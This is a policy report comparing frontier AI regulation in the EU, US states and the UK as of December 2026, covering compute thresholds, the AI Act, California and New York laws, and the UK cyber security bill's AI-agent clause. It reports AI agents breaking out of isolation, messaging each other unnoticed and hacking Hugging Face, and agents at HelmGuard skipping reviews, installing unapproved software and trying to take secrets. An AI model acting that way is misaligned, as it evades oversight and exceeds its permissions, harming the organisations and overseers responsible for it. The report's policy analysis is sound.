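# Frontier AI regulation in the EU and the US compared with the UK's approach to binding rules for advanced model developers

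## What counts as frontier AI regulation, and which rules exist?

Frontier AI regulation is the part of AI law that imposes duties on companies developing the most capable general-purpose models, because these models could cause severe harm. The European Union's AI Act has bound these developers since August 2025. California's statute took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. The United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on the subject in 2023 but has no equivalent act. As of 4 December 2026, it relied on voluntary testing, and the only AI provision it was close to passing was a clause in a cyber security bill.

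Frontier AI rules apply to the developers of advanced models. Most AI law instead governs what people do with AI, such as rules on recruitment software, deepfakes or medical devices, regardless of who built the underlying model.

### Why compute, and why developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and explain a chemistry paper, although its developer built it for none of these in particular. A statute cannot simply cover "the best models", because the frontier moves and a leading model of 2023 is unremarkable in 2026. Companies also need to know whether a law applies to them, preferably before paying to train a model, so most of these laws start from the amount of computation used in training.

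Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's line of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26.

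FLOP here means the total number of operations, not the number per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, mistakenly expands the unit as operations "per second", which would describe the hardware's speed. If a developer runs 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the speed stays the same, but the total passes 10^25 after about 29 days and 10^26 after about 290.

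Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it in advance from the planned size of the model and its data, whereas a model's capabilities are unknown until it has been built and tested. Compute is also documented, since the AI Act's required technical documentation includes the computing resources and time used for training. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, lists these requirements.

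Still, a model's danger depends on what it can do, which training compute doesn't directly measure. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from fewer operations, and a threshold that covered only a handful of models when legislators set it may later cover many ordinary ones. The EU has a partial remedy for dangerous models below the threshold because, as CSIS notes, it can designate smaller models directly.

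The alternative is to regulate uses. Under this approach, a hospital is responsible for the diagnostic tools it installs, a bank is responsible for its credit scoring, and each sector's existing regulator supervises them. The UK has leaned this way. In a Commons committee debate on the cyber security bill in February 2026 (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026), the minister described the bill as technology-agnostic and said that AI risks should mainly be handled at the point of use. This approach makes some sense because the same answer about toxins can be harmless in a pharmacology course and dangerous elsewhere, and a developer cannot foresee every setting.

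But some dangers arise before anyone has chosen a use for a model. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Miller writes in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, that this incident is widely assumed to be why the House of Lords added AI agents to the UK bill. No hospital or bank had deployed those agents, so a rule about deployment could have bound only OpenAI. Similarly, only those who hold a model's weights, the file of parameters that lets its holder run the model, can guard them against theft. A business that rents access to a model usually cannot inspect its training either. Because few companies can afford training runs of this size, a law aimed at them does not apply to most of the industry.

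These arguments support adding rules for developers, but they do not show that rules on uses are redundant, and the EU has both. They also do not settle how far up the supply chain a law should reach. California's SB 1047 would have covered developers, the companies that supply them with computing power, and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the narrower California and New York laws that followed bind only developers.

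### The harms in view

All the US state bills in CSIS's comparison cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control over the model.

Making a biological or chemical weapon takes practical knowledge that few people have. A model that answers laboratory questions as well as a specialist might help a less trained person complete the steps where earlier attempts failed.

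Of the harms from frontier AI, cyberattack has the most visible recent record. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, according to CSIS. Such findings can help defenders repair software or help attackers break in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, has tracked the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete unaided. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute found this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 estimated the doubling time at under five months.

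Loss of control means that a model acts outside its instructions and the people responsible fail to notice or cannot stop it. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the UK's minister for AI asks the country to prepare for serious incidents of this kind (Narayan, 2026). The Hugging Face attack is a small example. Whether it points towards larger ones is a matter of judgement. So is much of the case about weapons, because it rests more on tests and expert opinion than on events.

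CSIS reports that current US state bills count a risk as catastrophic only above a threshold of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation, violations of fundamental rights and environmental harm. A model that helped swing an election without injuring anyone could therefore concern the EU regulator but fall outside the state bills' definitions of catastrophic risk.

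### Duties, promises and codes

Many documents about frontier AI call for developers to assess their models, limit the risks and publish an account of how they do so. The documents differ in the consequences for developers who don't.

A binding duty comes from legislation, and a public authority can act against a company that breaches it, which is not the case for a voluntary commitment. The federal US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and AISI has similar arrangements. At the end of November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Companies could refuse without breaking the law. Official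 guidance can also be voluntary. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is harder to classify because signing it is optional but the duties it covers are binding. The AI Act requires, in broad terms, that the provider of a model with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable models) evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Code describes in detail how to do these things. A signatory can point to the Code as evidence that it meets the Act, while a company that declines to sign must show by other adequate means that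 it complies.

European law has a stronger tool of the same kind, the harmonised standard. In October 2026 the Commission cited the first one under the AI Act, which covers quality management for high-risk AI systems. The Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin bulletin explains that a provider applying this standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the provider is presumed to comply with the law on the points the standard covers. Signatories to the Code of Practice get no such presumption.

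California law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they identify, measure and limit severe risks. Each developer decides much of what its framework contains.

### The instruments

The table gives the position on 4 December 2026.

| Instrument | Key dates | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose AI models | In force 1 August 2024; duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | Binding in all member states | In effect and enforceable, with a grace period for older models |
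| California SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | Signed September 2025; effective January 2026 | Binding state law | In effect |
| New York RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | Passed June 2025; signed December 2025; effective January 2027 | Binding state law | Enacted, not yet in effect |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved 2026; annual independent audits from 2028 | Binding state law | Approved; audits not yet begun |
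| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Introduced 12 November 2025; AI amendment tabled 19 October 2026; back in the Lords 7 December 2026 | None until enacted | Before Parliament |

The American entries are all state laws. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes in a survey of the field that Congress has several bipartisan bills on audits, incident reports and evaluation before release, but none has become law. The Trump administration wants federal law to displace the state rules. Tam also lists a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts resemble the California and New York laws, but neither had passed when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026. CSIS found that Illinois kept a requirement for outside evaluation, which the California and New York legislatures had each considered and dropped.

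The UK bill fits poorly with these other rules because it is about the security of essential services, and most of it would be the same if frontier models did not exist. UK Parliament's official list of versions of the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that it had been through a Commons committee by February 2026, eight months before the government tabled its AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the detail will come in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

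Accounts of the clause differ considerably. Miller, who wants a tougher law, describes a power to gather information after someone has lost oversight or control of an AI agent. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), written in alarm at the clause, describes a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. Neither describes a standing duty to publish a safety framework or to evaluate a model before release, which is the core of the EU and US rules. The clause binds nobody yet. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives 7 December as the date for the Lords to consider the Commons' changes.

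### The EU timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the market, which the Act defines as first making it available in the EU. They apply wherever the provider is based, so an American developer that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a French one.

Those duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can now demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

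A model's release date affects when its provider must comply and when it can be fined. A provider that released a model in June 2025 can still be bringing it into compliance in December 2026. One that released a model in September 2025 had to comply immediately but could not be fined for another eleven months. A provider releasing a model today must comply immediately and can be fined if it doesn't. Because developers replace their leading models quickly, the grace period mostly covers models that are no longer at the frontier.

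The EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Official Journal published the final text on 24 July, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption. The regulation mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning AI in sensitive settings such as recruitment or medical devices, to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

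The delay does not apply to general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* states that the regulation neither suspends nor defers their existing obligations. The regulation did change the supervision of products built on these models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for an AI system when the same provider develops both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model thus deals with the AI Office about both. The Omnibus therefore widened the Commission's role in supervising the largest developers in the week before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

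A separate proposal, called simply the Digital Omnibus, is at an earlier stage. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported in late November that the Council had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and that talks can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own. The proposal covers, among other things, where companies report cybersecurity and data incidents, and it does not affect the dates above.

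### Bletchley and Seoul

Two international summits produced a shared set of promises before any of the American laws in the table existed. The EU was already working on its AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. In November 2023, the UK brought governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to cooperate on understanding it. The declaration gave companies no legal duties. In May 2024, at a second summit hosted by South Korea and the UK in Seoul, companies made their own commitments, with 20 signatories by CSIS's count. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No regulator enforced these commitments,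 and each company chose its own thresholds. CSIS nonetheless finds the same four elements in the Seoul text and in every other framework it compared: a safety framework, an assessment of risks, measures to reduce them, and publication. California and New York have since put the safety framework into statute and the EU has put it into the Code of Practice, while in the UK it remains voluntary.

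## What has the UK promised, and what is it legislating?

In 2023 a Conservative government chose to leave AI to Britain's existing regulators. Labour won the 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the largest AI developers, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to create them. Instead, it had added a clause about AI agents to a bill on the security of essential services such as energy, water and health.

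### The white paper and the manifesto

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. It asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office would oversee AI that handles personal data, and the medicines regulator would oversee AI in medical devices. The principles had no legal force, but ministers expected to introduce a statutory duty for regulators to consider them if experience showed a need for one.

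This arrangement suits a diagnostic tool better than a frontier model. A medicines regulator has powers over products sold for medical purposes, and a financial regulator has powers over banks. Neither has obvious authority over a San Francisco company that develops a general-purpose model, and no British regulator was responsible for assessing whether such a model could help someone make a pathogen. In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the government accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems might eventually need binding requirements, but it wanted to understand the risks better before legislating.

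Labour was less willing to wait, and in its June 2024 manifesto it promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise was narrow, covering a few companies rather than everyone who uses AI, and California and New York later legislated along similar lines. But Labour did not define the most powerful models, name a regulator or explain what the companies would have to do.

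The new government's first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out ministers' plans for the parliamentary session, followed on 17 July 2024. Ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. None of the roughly 40 bills they listed for the session was an AI bill. The list included the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which at that point had nothing to do with frontier models.

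### Delays in 2025 and 2026

For a few months a bill seemed close. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference that he would legislate the following year. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, more independence from ministers. The law would have been modest, since the companies had already agreed to the testing.

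Donald Trump returned to the White House in early 2025 hostile to AI regulation, and in February the UK joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. The *Guardian* reported that month that ministers were delaying the AI bill, partly to align with Washington. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright and would not be introduced before the next King's Speech.

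Widening the bill made it harder to pass. Few organised groups in Britain opposed duties on a handful of developers, but copyright had set musicians, publishers and film-makers against the technology industry. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, had just led the Lords in a months-long dispute with the government over AI and copyright in a separate data bill. A short safety bill would now have to wait until ministers had settled the copyright dispute too.

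The next King's Speech came on 13 May 2026. Ministers carried the unfinished cyber security bill over into the new session instead of letting it lapse, as Osborne Clarke reported that month. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. A reorganisation then removed the department that had sponsored the cyber bill, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took the bill over, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. On 7 September Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, updated the Commons on the government's AI policy. He warned that frontier AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own, but his update listed no frontier AI bill.

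### The minister's reasons, and the copyright claim

Pressure for a bill grew during September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, and more reports emerged of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan responded at the Labour Party conference by claiming the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities and might escape human control. He saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

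Narayan gave two reasons, arguing that Britain lacks the energy supply and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law makes it illegal in any case to develop a frontier language model in the UK.

British copyright law does restrict the training of commercial models. Training involves copying enormous amounts of text and images, and the law generally reserves copying to the owner of the work. An exception for computer analysis of text and data covers only non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain therefore needs to use its own material, obtain licences or find works that are not under copyright.

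John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was nonetheless "overstating the position under English law". Buyers thought the minister was describing how difficult and expensive it is to obtain rights over datasets of that size. A developer that trains on works without permission may infringe copyright, but this is unlikely to be a crime, and it is generally up to the owners of the works to sue. The owners can also choose to sell a licence, whereas a ban would apply whether or not private companies could agree on a price.

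Where the copying happens also matters. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed Breese to the case that Getty Images, a picture agency, brought against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. Getty claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by copying its pictures for training. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned that claim. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the trained model was itself an infringing copy. On that ruling, a company can train a model abroad on unlicensed works and offer it in Britain without infringing UK copyright through the training.

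This is a serious problem for Narayan's argument, because the leading models that people use in Britain come mostly from American companies. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that he made the point himself about two weeks later, in a speech on 12 October. He said other countries were developing much of the technology on which Britain's economy, public services and national security would depend, and called this "a question of democratic power". The lack of British data centres does nothing about these foreign models either.

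Even a copyright ban without loopholes would be a poor substitute for safety law, because copyright concerns who owns the training data, not what the finished model can do. A developer that paid for all its training data could still train a model that helps people attack computer networks, and UK law would not require it to test the model first. The government was also not committed to keeping the restriction. In December 2024 it had consulted on a new exception that would let commercial developers train on works unless the owners opted out.

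### The October announcements

In his 12 October speech, Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and he told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Companies had promised something similar at the Seoul summit in 2024. In Britain, companies still decided this themselves, because the minister had no power to stop a release on those grounds.

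Most of Narayan's announcements concerned the government's own defences. He told Parliament in a written statement the same day that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments' software, and he extended the work. Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and a taskforce under Lord Vallance would lead the wider policy and report to the prime minister. Narayan also confirmed that AISI had regained access to the newest American models before release. The Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the US from examining them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

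Narayan was considering whether the cyber security bill could do more about AI. He mentioned identifying and reporting near misses, reducing the risk AI poses across organisations, and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services that are attacked, not to AI companies. The government proposed a new power a week later, but her objection about obligations on developers is harder to answer.

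### What the cyber security bill was for

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which require providers of essential services, such as electricity, drinking water and healthcare, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The regulations also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. The bill extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and lets regulators apply them to critical suppliers.

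Ministers had good reasons unrelated to frontier models to update the cyber security rules. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counted 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to September 2025, up from 89 a year earlier, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The law firm puts the annual cost of cyber attacks to the economy at almost £15 billion.

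The government meant the scheme to be narrow. "We regulate only where we must," a minister said in support of the bill, according to Westminster Brief. The minister called the regulations a targeted intervention, precise in scope, to protect the most essential services. The bill is therefore an awkward fit for rules on AI developers. The scheme covers electricity companies because people need electricity, whereas the case for regulating frontier developers rests on what their models might do, whoever their customers are.

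For the Lords' committee stage in September, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of digital services. According to her explanatory note in the UK Parliament amendment papers, this was a probing amendment, meant to make ministers state whether the definition already covered generative AI models, including language models and AI agents. Lord Birt proposed adding software and digital platforms to the same list.

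Other parliamentarians wanted to go further. Lord Tarassenko sought statutory powers for AISI, partly because of the Hugging Face attack in July. According to Mondaq, about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days unnoticed. About 700 of them then carried out the attack. Lord Birt argued that the bill, which covered 12 sectors of national infrastructure, left out too much of the economy, and he proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience. Lord Holmes, who had earlier introduced a bill for a single AI regulator, supported him, but the government resisted the proposal. In the Commons, Computer Weekly reported, Alex Sobel had proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres hosting dangerous AI.

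Ministers meanwhile proposed expanding the bill with 64 amendments of their own. Lord Holmes said these would create a separate regime for high-risk technology vendors and could force companies to submit some contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance.

### What the AI clause does

The government tabled its AI clause on 19 October 2026. According to Telecompaper, the clause's stated purpose is to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

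Miller describes the trigger as an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. After such an incident, the government could gather information about what went wrong. Suppose a water company uses an agent to maintain its software. If the agent starts deleting files and the engineers cannot stop it, they have lost control. They have lost oversight if it makes unauthorised changes for a week before anyone notices, even though they could have stopped it at any time.

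Miller objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. He says many businesses have little idea what their agents are doing, so the wording might miss the most careless ones. The objection is partly about wording, and ministers could address it by defining the term to include agents that nobody was supervising. But the clause's scope was still vague when MPs debated it in late November. Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

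A more substantial gap is that companies don't have to report near misses. Miller's company, HelmGuard, began monitoring its own agents and found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed outside software without approval. One tried to fetch secrets from a live system, but the company's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into long tasks, so a person checking only the final result could easily have missed them. Because the attempt to fetch secrets failed, it didn't count as an incident, and any report of it would be voluntary.

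A week before the government tabled the clause, the minister listed near misses first among his examples of what the bill might address. According to Miller, the clause deals mainly with his last example, the investigation of incidents. Serious incidents are rare, so a regulator that learns only from them will learn slowly. Aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions for the same reason. Voluntary reporting might still produce useful information, but companies have an obvious reason not to report an agent that almost broke into their own systems.

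Smith describes much stronger powers. On her reading, the government could inspect companies and their platforms and require developers to test their models themselves, and politicians could sanction those that did not comply. The bill as introduced allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches of its other duties.

Ministers will fill in much of the detail through secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually approve or reject but cannot amend. Telecompaper reports that the same package of amendments limits information sharing with other countries to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These partners include the EU's member states and the US, where most frontier developers are based.

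### A power over developers anywhere?

Smith and Miller disagree partly about whom the government could investigate and partly about when. On the first point, the government fairly clearly needs to be able to investigate companies abroad. A British rule about incidents in essential services would otherwise be of little use, because the company that trained the model will often be American, and its staff may be the only people who know how the agent behaved in testing or why a safeguard failed. The bill already covers companies that manage IT for British customers from abroad, so including foreign companies would not be new.

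Smith goes further and argues that a developer could come into the scheme as a critical supplier simply because an energy company or data centre used its model, or built something on its open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Under the bill as introduced, however, a regulator would have to designate the supplier. It could do so only if the supplier directly supplied an organisation in the scheme and a failure in the supplier's systems could disrupt the service badly enough to significantly affect the economy or daily life.

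An energy company that uses a chatbot to draft letters would not meet that test, since the power would stay on if the chatbot failed. A company that let an agent balance the electricity grid might well meet it. The open-weight example looks weakest, because a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may have no dealings with the energy company. Smith is right that the scheme could cover developers, but only if they were important to a British service, however powerful their models were.

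It is less certain when the government could act, but Miller's account fits the other evidence better. The words he quotes describe something that has already gone wrong, the government's stated purpose is to learn how incidents occur, and the NIS rules exist to protect essential services. A power to test a model is consistent with all this if investigators use it to reproduce a failure. Letting ministers order tests of any new model before release would go well beyond the rest of the scheme. The most likely reading is therefore a fact-finding power with a long geographical reach. The regulations could still widen or narrow it, and Smith's worry about broad discretion is reasonable while ministers struggle to give an example.

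In the grid example, the clause should apply on either account if the agent ignored its instructions and cut off power to a city. The clause might not cover the Hugging Face attack, which is supposed to have inspired it. OpenAI had certainly lost control of its agents, but their target was not a British essential service.

### How Parliament dealt with the clause

Smith also complains about the lack of scrutiny, and the dates partly support her. The Commons finished its main work on the bill on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's record. The Lords committees on the constitution and on delegated powers, which examine whether a bill gives ministers too much discretion, reported on it in July. The government tabled the AI clause three months later, at the last stage where the Lords normally make substantial changes.

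Smith expected the Lords debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. MPs did debate the bill again on 24 November, when Onwurah asked her question, but they were considering a package of Lords amendments. That allows much less detailed scrutiny than a committee that goes through a bill clause by clause and takes evidence from outside experts.

On 4 December 2026 the bill was near the end of its passage through Parliament but was not yet law. A bill passes back and forth between the two houses until they agree on the same text, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Once the houses agreed, the bill would need royal assent, the monarch's formal approval, and ministers would still have to consult on the regulations and make them.

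### Burnham's evidence and the Manchester Compact

Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. Three days earlier, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, had announced disruption to its online services, and it later confirmed a cyber attack. Burnham said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this was an early assessment, not a completed forensic finding.

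Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that AI tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, IBTimes UK reports. The attacks had, however, become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Burnham used the DWP attack to argue for passing the cyber security bill, but the attack is a poor example of what the bill would do. The DWP is a government department, and 10 Downing Street has promised only an amendment committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The AI clause would probably not apply either, because if criminals directed an AI tool at the DWP and it did what they wanted, nobody had lost control of it.

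Burnham's larger concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. AISI had briefed him on the risk in a letter, which he asked it to publish. The institute warned that if current trends continue, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Burnham called this a tipping point. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the *Financial Times* saw a significant shift in a prime minister for whom AI had seemed largely peripheral in July.

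The main proposal was international. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers share what they know about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents promptly.
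- Outside experts can verify that companies are keeping those risks under control.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on openness and independent checking resemble rules elsewhere. EU law requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Britain has no such general duties for frontier developers, so it would be asking other governments to support principles that it had not put into its own law. The only bill Burnham offered alongside the guardrails was the cyber security bill. Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactics, suggested to ITPro that the UK could act alone by making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

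Developers would find an international agreement harder to avoid than a British act if the United States and China both applied it, because companies train most of the leading models in those two countries. Both belong to the G20, but the G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not bind companies, so the compact would be voluntary in each country unless its government made it law. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027, more than three years after Labour made its manifesto promise.

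## Who makes the rules in the United States?

Binding American rules for frontier developers come from the states because Congress has not passed any. For about a year, an executive order from President Joe Biden required developers to report on their largest models to the federal government, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### The federal reporting rule

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where a statute gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. His order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The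 company had to describe its training and security measures, identify who held the model's weights and hand over the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm.

This was only a duty to inform officials, so a company could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. The department had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which he could do without a vote in Congress. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in the state bills back to Biden's order.

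### California tries twice

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. This "kill switch" was among the bill's most disputed provisions, and CSIS notes that it went well beyond anything the EU considered while negotiating the AI Act. Developers of open-weight models were especially worried because they cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener amended the bill to exclude copies outside the developer's control, but much of the industry still opposed it.

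In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that the law might give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill's rules applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

A year later, however, Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out models by training compute, so his objection to size thresholds cannot fully explain the veto. The main change was in what developers had to do. An expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, published in June 2025, recommended transparency and suggested that independent experts test the models. Wiener's new bill required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but did not require a kill switch. Legislators added a requirement to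 use an outside evaluator in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used one.

### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. An early version required outside evaluation, but legislators dropped that requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. The version they passed still prohibited developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text much closer to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents.

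Illinois went further by keeping the compulsory audits, and the timing may be part of the reason. California and New York settled their texts in 2025. By June 2026, when the Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature, the risks were harder to dismiss as speculative. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos because of its hacking abilities.

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones that resemble what the industry already does have become law. A modest state law can still have national effects because developers train one model for the whole country, and few would give up customers in California to avoid publishing a safety framework.

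In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 failed after the Republican White House intervened. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the June primary and plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

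### Attempts to displace state law

Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Without such a clause, a court can still set aside a state law that conflicts with federal law. Both kinds of preemption require a federal law, and there is none on frontier AI safety.

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The administration then tried other means. Its AI Action Plan, published that month, recommended that agencies limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI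 laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts some state AI laws by implication. Its example was Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law about discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to erase state laws.

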